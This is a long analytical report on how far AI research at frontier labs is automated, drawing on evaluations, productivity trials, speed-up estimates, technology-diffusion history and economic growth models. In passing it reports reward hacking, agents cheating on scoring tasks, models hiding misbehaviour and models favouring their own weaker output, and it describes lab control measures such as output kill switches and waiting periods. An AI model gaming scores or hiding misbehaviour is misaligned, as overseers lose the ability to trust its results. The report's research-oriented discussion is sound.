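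An agent trained or told to maximize a score may raise it without doing the intended task, which is one reason people still have to check the gains. Chan and colleagues list this behavior, called reward hacking, among the reasons AI systems could make more errors than people and need more oversight.

### Choosing what to try

Research judgement is hard to test because nobody knows how rejected projects would have turned out. Early in 2026, Chan and colleagues found that most tests of AI's research skills covered software engineering and left out choosing ideas.

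In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a large part of its own staff's work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

This is one kind of task at one organisation. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more research.

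Chan and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark and sometimes outperformed human experts. But those predictions could be checked against benchmark results, whereas METR's staff had to judge each design themselves.

### Judging what a result means

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

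The average was 82%, but none of the tasks was done well enough to accept without changes. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last fault may be the most serious for automation, because a researcher who cannot recognise better work cannot improve by comparing their own work with it. The exception was an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor.

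Epoch is one small organisation and its graders have their own taste, but METR's staff also found that models fell short of people when they set them to score philosophical arguments. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation across the sciences, similarly describes current systems as strong at literature search, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results and rejecting poor directions. It classifies even the systems that go from idea to finished paper as "human-verified", because a person still has to decide whether to believe their papers.

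### Why more code need not mean more research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This does not mean that Anthropic's research went eight times as fast.

Code has to pass through other steps before it is useful. Suppose a team writes eight changes a day, its reviewers can check ten, and agents then raise the number written to 40. The team ships ten, a 25% gain from five times as much code, unless the reviewers start approving changes without checking them properly. For a similar reason, FORTRAN cut the cost of programming at General Motors much less than it sped up coding.

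Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure does imply. If a researcher used to spend half of each week on code and half on everything else, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions, then cutting coding time to zero would allow twice as many projects and at most twice as much code. Since an eightfold increase is impossible on that assumption, he argues that either code has replaced some of the other work, for example because trying an idea is now quicker than thinking it through, or people are writing code they would not have bothered with before.

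Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. A common formula in economics treats coding and other research work as partial substitutes. With equal shares, output is proportional to the square root of the product of the two, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

This depends heavily on the quality of the code. Kwa assumes that a line is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold and the formula gives 2. If three-quarters of the lines add nothing, it gives 1.4. Kwa says some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A reader commented on Kwa's note that his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

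### Trials and surveys

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run by METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

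METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. The trial therefore probably missed the largest gains, and METR decided to change the design.

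Both trials tested tools from 2025, before most of the rise in time horizons, so the 19% slowdown provides almost no evidence about agents in December 2026. The result still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed, which matters for every staff survey since.

Partly for this reason, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report. It also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. Suppose an agent makes a set of charts in one hour that would have taken a researcher ten. The speed gain is tenfold, but if the researcher would never have spent more than an hour on them, the gain in value is close to zero.

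### Measures that answer different questions

Much of the disagreement about how far automation has gone comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

| Measure | What it shows | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | how much coding people have handed over | 8 times as much merged at Anthropic | extra code may be worth little |
| Time horizon | what a model could do on its own | up to 27 hours | tasks are tidier than real work |
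| Staff survey | how useful people find AI | varies by survey | people misjudge their own speed |
| Controlled trial | time saved on a given task | 4 to 18%, with 2025 tools | slow, and developers refuse to work without AI |
| Speed of model improvement | the combined effect on progress | about 2 times at Anthropic | hard to separate AI from other causes |

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation because they think no single one tracks it well. Some would be fairly easy for a company to report, such as the number of researchers it employs or the share of its research budget spent on computing. Another is a list of the actions that agents may take without a person's approval, which would show where people are no longer involved. They also want trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. If AI alone did best, people would be adding nothing on those tasks,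 which is the point that Cotra calls supremacy.

Companies have begun to publish some data on how much of their research is automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how researchers divide their time, how much the company's agents cost relative to its staff, and counts of experiments and lines of code. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, complains that each developer reports different statistics and that the field has no agreed measure, so it is hard to tell which company has automated more.

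### How much faster is progress?

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

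The calculation behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks.

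METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. AI's share is the least certain part of the estimate, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone over the same months without AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that its release could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as a sign that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to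 1.3 times this year.

The gains seem to get smaller as a measure gets closer to finished research. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold. At OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works. If those days were as valuable as human ones, research there would run at over four times the human-only rate. The estimate for actual model improvement at Anthropic is about twofold. These figures come from two companies and three methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but the ranking is what one would expect if people still limit the later stages.

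### Checkable tasks first

AI has not so far automated tasks in order from simple to complex. Programming tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours are complex, and the best models finish half of them. Models still score philosophical arguments worse than people do, though this probably takes a person far less time.

Whether someone can check the answer predicts the order in which tasks are automated much better. Agents are furthest ahead in coding, debugging and raising a score, which all give quick feedback. People still do most of the work of choosing a direction and interpreting results, where feedback is slow or disputed. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that needs a score for each attempt. This works well for programs that pass or fail tests, but is much harder to apply to a research direction that may take a year to evaluate.

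The results on research judgement fit this pattern. Models did fairly well at choosing between ideas when a benchmark decided the answer, but badly at designing evaluations when METR's staff judged the work. The models and tasks differed, though, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Some of the models' apparent weakness in judgement could be a fault in the tests, since METR's own staff decided which designs counted as useful. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so they may develop judgement later, though the evidence doesn't yet show how much later.

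If automation depends on how easily results can be checked, AI research is easier to automate than most sciences. Its experiments are programs that often produce a numerical result, whereas a biologist may wait months for an animal study. *AutoResearch AI* finds that automation has gone faster in computing and mathematics than in laboratory biology, medicine or the social sciences. Chan and colleagues worry that AI safety research will speed up less than work on making models more capable, because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour.

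## Which causes of delay apply to AI laboratories?

Most of the causes that delayed the dial telephone are weak or absent at a company that uses AI to automate its own research. Bell's early switches connected calls no better than operators did, and its later ones saved too little money in small towns. AI research still has the first problem, since models choose and interpret experiments worse than people do, but it has hardly any of the second. AI companies also have a source of delay that Bell lacked, because some of them now hold back working models on safety grounds.

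The ordinary engineering firm in the table, by contrast, designs pumps or bridges for clients and rents its AI from a developer.

| Cause of delay | Telephone exchange | AI laboratory | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality below human level | about 30 years | yes, in choosing and judging research | yes, in more of the work |
| Fixed cost per site | high | low, apart from computing | moderate, and heavy for small firms |
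| Number of sites | thousands | a handful | many thousands |
| Physical equipment to replace | switches, telephones, some buildings | almost none | little at the desk, much in testing and building |
| Customers to retrain | every subscriber | none | clients and inspectors |
| Connected tasks | strong within an exchange | moderate, mainly at review | strong |
| Labour supply | cheap operators slowed it, shortages sped it up | speeds it up | speeds it up, but less |
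| Regulation | probably sped it up | little so far | strong where safety is at stake |
| Worker resistance | little | little | some |

### Inside the laboratory

Agents already write much of the code at the leading companies, so poor quality now causes delay mainly in open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In a testing programme called CRUX, they asked agents to carry out AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. One round of tests cannot show whether the gap is closing, but they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

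The engineering firm probably has a bigger quality problem. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argued that AI companies concentrate on the skills that speed up their own research, because those gains help produce further gains, and work on other skills only if they bring in money. Paleka noted that nearly all the competent agents of 2025 were coding agents, and expected a year or two in which public models would do much worse at unrelated work than they could with proper training.

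The number of sites matters most for the national pace. AI research has only a handful of leading sites, so it is closer to the imaginary country with four exchanges, where the national share moved in jumps, than to the one with 100. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If those gaps also separate the dates on which each company automates its research, automation would spread among the leaders in about a year, compared with 59 years at Bell.

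Converting a site costs little for a company that has trained its own model, because another copy needs only computing power. But computing power is expensive, and agents compete for it with the experiments they are supposed to run. The engineering firm can rent a model by the month, so the model's price is not its main obstacle. Its fixed cost is connecting the model to old drawings, records and approved procedures, and this work does not shrink in proportion to the firm. Like the small town, a small firm therefore faces a similar fixed cost to a larger one but has much less work to save.

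Physical equipment causes very little delay in an AI laboratory, since most of its experiments are programs. An engineering firm can automate its calculations just as easily, but somebody still has to build and test the pumps it designs.

Telephone companies had to teach every subscriber to dial. When an AI researcher starts using an agent, only the people who built it have to learn anything, not the laboratory's customers. Paleka thinks this gives the laboratory more power over its own speed than any single researcher or the wider economy has. Its managers know which steps slow the work and can train a model for them. They can also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it. An engineering firm can do little of this with a rented model, and its clients and inspectors also have to accept the results.

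It is harder to judge how much the connections between tasks delay automation at AI laboratories. Agents work in the same files as people do, so a company can hand over one task at a time, much as computer centres adopted FORTRAN one program at a time. But people then have to review far more code than they used to. This resembles the loss of congruence in Feigenbaum and Gross's model, because a firm that automates writing code without automating checking it gets only part of the saving. The problem is probably milder than in a telephone exchange without dials, since code can wait for review, whereas a call has to be connected at once. Design work at an engineering firm is connected to more tasks, many of them done outside the firm by suppliers, builders and insurers.

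Expensive labour speeds up automation. Under the cost rule, a machine that costs $6 an hour is worth using in place of a researcher who costs $300 an hour once it works at one-fiftieth of the researcher's speed. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a laboratory would use a clumsy agent that a small engineering office with cheaper labour would reject.

No US law yet requires a company to wait before using a new model in its own research. Engineering firms face much more regulation where a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI use trails invention by decades in safety-critical fields, largely for safety reasons.

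Workers at AI companies do not seem to resist AI tools. METR's second trial ran into trouble because so many developers refused to work without them. Resistance is more likely at an engineering firm, where the staff did not choose the technology and may have a professional licence to protect. The cockpit unions show how long a skilled group can resist when it can make a safety argument to a regulator.

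### How long new technologies usually take

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries took an average of 45 years to adopt a major invention, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries. Their 2008 version of the paper gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage figures, since use climbs steeply soon after adoption and then flattens. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first US steamboat patent, and Japan adopted them in 1901, 113 years after it. Comin and Hobijn left out about a third of the combinations of country and technology because the data were too erratic.

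Newer technologies have arrived faster. Countries adopted inventions about 4.3 years sooner for each decade later that the invention appeared, and the pattern was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it. Comin and Hobijn add that it cannot go on for ever. (A lag that keeps shrinking by 4.3 years a decade soon reaches zero.)

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and found an average of 41 years. The telephone took 51 years, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. In their summary, they report a fall from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. It is unclear how they date those periods, since the only two technologies in their data from after 2000 averaged 7 years and 2 years.

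These very short lags need some caution, because the starting date differs from one technology to the next.

| Technology | Start of the count | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | first silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | first reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 |
| 2G mobile | commercial launch, 1991 | 8 |
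| 3G mobile | public launch, 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile | commercial launch, 2009 | 2 |

The count begins with a laboratory device or prototype for solar power and electric cars. For mobile networks it begins when a company started selling the service, so the mobile figures leave out the years of development. They also leave out slow cases, because the data end in 2023, too early for any country to have a 20-year lag for 4G.

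The speed-up over two centuries still looks real, since Comin and Hobijn found it in older technologies too, but it is weaker in rich countries. Fink and colleagues' equation for advanced economies implies that the lag halves with each century or so, and gives a lag of about 10 years for something invented in 2020. The year of invention accounts for only a fifth of the variation in those countries, so the actual lag could easily be 3 or 30 years.

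Technologies can arrive sooner without spreading faster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites work by Comin and Mestieri in which the time before a technology first appeared in a country fell, while the time until most people used it may have grown. In a related paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013), Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology but falling behind in how much they use it.

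These lags run from a technology's invention to its use across a whole country, so they include the years engineers spent making it work. They don't measure how quickly one firm changes once the technology is good enough, which is what a forecaster wants to know about an AI laboratory. The 45-year average may be a fair warning for engineering firms in general, but FORTRAN is a closer match for a laboratory. It accounted for half of new instructions 19 months after its release.

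### A day or a decade

On an online forum, one participant guessed that AI would actually do 99% of AI research only about a day after it became able to. Another called this wildly optimistic, arguing that redundancies take at least six months under most countries' rules and that the people due for replacement would resist. The critic put the shortest plausible gap at roughly a decade, give or take five years, and gave the example of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house to a new owner. Existing AI can already check the documents and identities involved, the critic wrote, yet solicitors have not replaced their staff. Someone replied that the research would be largely automated well before the 99% mark, which would come at the end of a gradual shift.

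Part of this dispute is over whether "automated" means that machines do the work, as the optimist uses it, or that workers have left the payroll, as the critic does. New York's newspapers installed their computers within a few years but kept paying their printers until the printers retired. An AI company could likewise let agents do all its research without dismissing anyone, so redundancy law would not slow the research.

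Conveyancing is also a poor comparison for an AI laboratory. It has thousands of small offices, each liable for its mistakes, and clients who buy a house only a few times in their lives. An AI company has one office that matters, can undo most errors by running the experiment again, and competes with rivals a few months behind. Unlike Bell's switches, which could not install themselves, a model good enough to do nearly all of AI research could also do much of the work of fitting itself into the company, including writing the tools that the staff need.

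That is a strong case for a short lag, but one day is too short to test the model. Companies have already seen agents cheat on scoring tasks, and an agent with access to a company's whole codebase could do far more damage than one that answers questions. Managers would want a record of good behaviour first, as they would with a new employee. With a new model every few months, they may have to restart that record before finishing it.

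Security also causes delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These restrictions make agents safer but less useful, just as a person would find research harder without internet access.

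Organisational change is the slowest item on the list in most industries. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They want such bottlenecks studied and shortened, and criticise people who treat them as fixed. Their argument is mostly about what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. For AI research, they rely more on the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, so somebody could accept their view of medicine and still expect laboratories to automate quickly.

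Paleka expects the automation of AI research to go fairly steadily, because companies work on it all the time and have already taken the easy gains. Other desk jobs, such as teaching or writing novels, would change abruptly once the companies turned to them. Bell's pattern was the reverse, with a sudden change in each town and a gradual one across the country.

The prediction about other jobs seems less secure than the one about research. It may be right about what models can do, because a company that has automated its own research could quickly train a model for a new trade. But each firm's use of the model would still depend on its clients, inspectors and old records. An engineer might go from having no useful assistant to an excellent one within months, then wait years for the firm to let it sign off a drawing. Paleka is also cautious about the research prediction and does not claim to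 know whether progress will stay smooth throughout.

### Waiting on purpose

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two months later he said that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He calls this an experiment and a first small step. Anthropic also postponed the main training run (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

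Amodei would like a longer delay to become law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for legislation on the most advanced AI, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors. A government agency could extend this period substantially. The aim is to stop models from building their own successors without people taking part or understanding what happens.

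OpenAI has put reviews in the same place. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its November document describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. Such a review ends when the reviewers are satisfied, so its length is harder to predict than that of a fixed wait, and it could in principle be much longer.

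The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has tried to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the group's forecasting model for two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
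| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the second row generous, because under them the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay would shrink if a company could avoid the wait by describing an upgrade as minor, so the effect of any such law would depend heavily on how it defines a new model.

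The estimated delay to full automation is about the length of a single wait, even though a company would probably train several models before then. The likely reason is that researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime, so each wait delays progress by only part of its length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Adding up six 14-day waits gives 84 days, three times Lifland's larger estimate for a 14-day wait. Häggström considers the promise hopelessly small either way.

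Lifland estimates that the postponed training run matters even less, delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks a very substantial delay, but the two are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months over a rival, so the decision may do Anthropic considerable commercial harm. It delays the field only a little, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped.

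The history of other trades suggests why a voluntary wait is fragile. Chicago's stonecutters could shut down the planing machines in their own city but not those at Indiana's quarries, whereas the federal rule on flight engineers covered every airline. Amodei's proposed law would work more like the airline rule, at least within the United States. Lifland doubts this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

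A forecaster therefore has to predict decisions as well as technology. In 1919, someone who knew the price of switches and the size of every town could have guessed roughly when each town would convert. Forecasters have no comparable information to predict whether Anthropic's 14 days will become 90 or lapse the first time a rival pulls ahead.

### Choosing the past that fits

One objection to the whole exercise is that history contains so many machines that anyone can find one to support a conclusion they have already reached. In a forum debate about patterns in invention, a critic argued that a writer who can choose the technology, the period and the measure can draw any lesson at all. The critic's main example was the atomic bomb. Early bombs look like a modest advance in explosive power per dollar and an enormous one in energy per kilogram. Physicists who knew how much energy a uranium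 nucleus releases could have predicted the bomb's importance, but nobody could have predicted it from the trend in conventional explosives.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mostly about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. One of their examples of extrapolation is the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s he took the rate at which coal output was doubling, which did not last, and turned it into a law of accelerating progress. He eventually predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

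The telephone is an easy example to misuse. In March 2026 a columnist at the news site Semafor used it to argue that most people of working age today will keep their jobs, because operators lasted at least six decades after the invention of a switch "more than capable" of replacing them. But the switch was not that capable for roughly its first thirty years, at least in large cities, and operator numbers later held up partly because people made many more calls. The column also includes a dissent from the economist Anton Korinek, who is "super worried" about large job losses as early as 2026. A similarly selective argument for his view could cite cinema musicians, who lost their work in about four years.

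The objection defeats an argument that goes straight from a resemblance to a date, such as "AI is like the telephone, so it will take ninety years". It is weaker against a comparison of causes, because people can check whether each cause applies to AI without deciding which old machine AI resembles. For example, they can find out whether AI companies have thousands of sites to convert. Evidence that researchers need a year to learn to work with agents would change the verdict on retraining, regardless of what happened in Santa Catalina.

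The list of causes has a similar weakness, however, because it is based on telephone switching. It omits a shortage of computing power, since Bell never had to choose between running its switches and designing better ones. It also omits managers' fear of what their own machine might do.

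## How do forecasts get from partly to fully automated AI research?

Forecasters can roughly measure how much of AI research is automated today, but they have to make assumptions about how the rest will be automated, and those assumptions lead to very different dates. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which the last human tasks hold back growth for decades, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace whole research staffs as early as 2027. Much of the difference depends on how much the tasks that still need people slow down the automated ones, and on how quickly those remaining tasks are automated.

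### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if it limits total output however fast the other tasks become. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as wheels and engines do in a car, so a factory short of engines gains nothing from extra wheels. If σ is between zero and one, more of one task's output makes up for some of the shortage in another, but every task is still essential.

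Suppose that a project consists of many equally important tasks, all done by people. Free machines then take over a share *a* of the tasks and do as much of them as anyone could want, and the people move to the remaining tasks. Output is multiplied by:

(1 − a)^(1/(σ − 1))

| Share of tasks automated | Output, σ = 0 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
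| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The σ = 0 column repeats the ten-step project, where automating nine steps gave at most a tenfold gain. The gain is larger at σ = 0.5 because unlimited machine work partly makes up for the scarce human work.

Steady automation can produce a late, steep rise in output, for example if machines take over 10% of the original tasks each year for ten years.

| Year | Share automated | Output, σ = 0 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
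|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

With σ at zero, output doubles in the first five years and rises fivefold in the next four. It then rises tenfold in eleven months, although the machines take over tasks no faster than before. Someone who had watched output for eight years would probably underestimate its later growth.

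The result depends on machines taking over the same share of the original tasks each year until none are left. If they instead take over a tenth of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows by about 11% a year with σ at zero, or 23% with σ at 0.5, and growth never speeds up. In both patterns, machines take over a tenth of the tasks in the first year, so the two are hard to distinguish from early data.

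The formula also assumes that a task is either automated or not. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have studied jobs whose tasks are linked more closely, so that poor work on one lowers the value of the rest. Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it, and the value of the result is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the others instead of a quarter. The product of those three qualities rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4, so the result is worth more if the machine does its task more than about 42% as well as the worker did.

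By the same arithmetic, the second task is worth handing over once a machine reaches 59% of the worker's original quality, and the third once it reaches 100%. The fourth is worth handing over only at four times the original quality, because the worker now spends the whole day on it. A person can therefore keep the last task long after a machine could do it acceptably.

### When the machines are not free

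Tadepalli accounts for the cost of running AI by separating capability, the share of research tasks an AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Efficiency determines how much artificial labour a company has.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5. The last two columns assume that a company's computing power can do 100 times or 10 times as much work as its human researchers.

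| Share of tasks AI can do | Free, unlimited AI | AI labour 100 times human | AI labour 10 times human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 4 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 55 times | 11 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 101 times | 11 times |

The cost of AI hardly matters at 50% automation, because people are the scarce input, but it largely determines output at 99%. Once AI can do nearly any task, a company's output is just the sum of its human and artificial labour, and further gains in capability add nothing until the AI becomes cheaper to run. The huge numbers that the simple formula gives for the last few percent of tasks apply only to a company with enormous computing power.

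Tadepalli then asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and computers, a scenario forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Because of diminishing returns, this requires capability and efficiency each to more than double every time the total research done doubles. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the margins of error are wide and extend below one for both. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

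Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency improves. Growth becomes explosive in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments use. If AI makes ideas and code plentiful, running the experiments may limit progress.

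How much this matters again depends on σ, this time between research labour and computing power. Suppose the two are equally important and σ is 0.5. A company with 50 times as much labour and the same computers would then progress only 1.96 times as fast, and no amount of labour could more than double its speed. A company with a fiftieth of the labour would progress about 25 times more slowly.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue against a lopsided result of this kind. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power:

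- SlowCorp has 800 staff, none better than today's median researcher, and one week to work.
- NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 staff and a year.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all as good as the best researchers in the world, and 50 years.

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers each think 50 times as fast as a person. Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should then speed up progress at least as much, unless more research labour happens to stop being useful at about the amount companies have now. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speed-up. Someone who expects a much smaller one would need to explain why the two steps differ.

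The formula with σ at 0.5 is one such explanation. In effect, the argument assumes that σ is close to one, so that multiplying labour by 50 helps about as much as dividing it by 50 hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the objection with wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop, but a farmer with a hundred times the water gains little. They reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without a shortage of labour or computing power stalling the field. They also doubt that companies have already bought all the useful labour, since no salary can buy a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast.

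The reply about history is fair but incomplete. Computing power grew enormously while the number of researchers also grew, so the past is much better evidence about the effects of plentiful computing than about those of a large, sudden increase in labour. The 20-fold figure rests on intuition about companies that have never existed. However, a company with much more labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments, which would ease the limit somewhat.

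### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti are the only modellers here who estimate the key numbers from the automation of ordinary industries. They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Their other evidence is that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

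They also needed the share of tasks done by machines in each decade, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". The estimates for private business as a whole are 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The remaining share therefore shrank by about 1.7% of itself each year, which is the pattern with no late rise.

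They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Productivity, measured as output that extra workers and equipment do not account for, grew by 1.2% a year over that period. Better machines on the old tasks would soon have made little difference, because the tasks people still did would have limited total output.

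They run their model forward under two assumptions. In the first, machines in every industry keep improving at the average pace of American business. Growth speeds up because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model no longer describes a real economy by then.

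In the slower version, the economy looks almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. Even if the model were exactly right, a forecaster could not use economic data from the 2020s to tell which of the two will happen.

These results depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates of past automation. If the true rate was half the estimate, the smallest advantage of machines over people that fits the data falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The freezing result holds up better when σ changes, falling from 87% to 57% if σ is 0.1.

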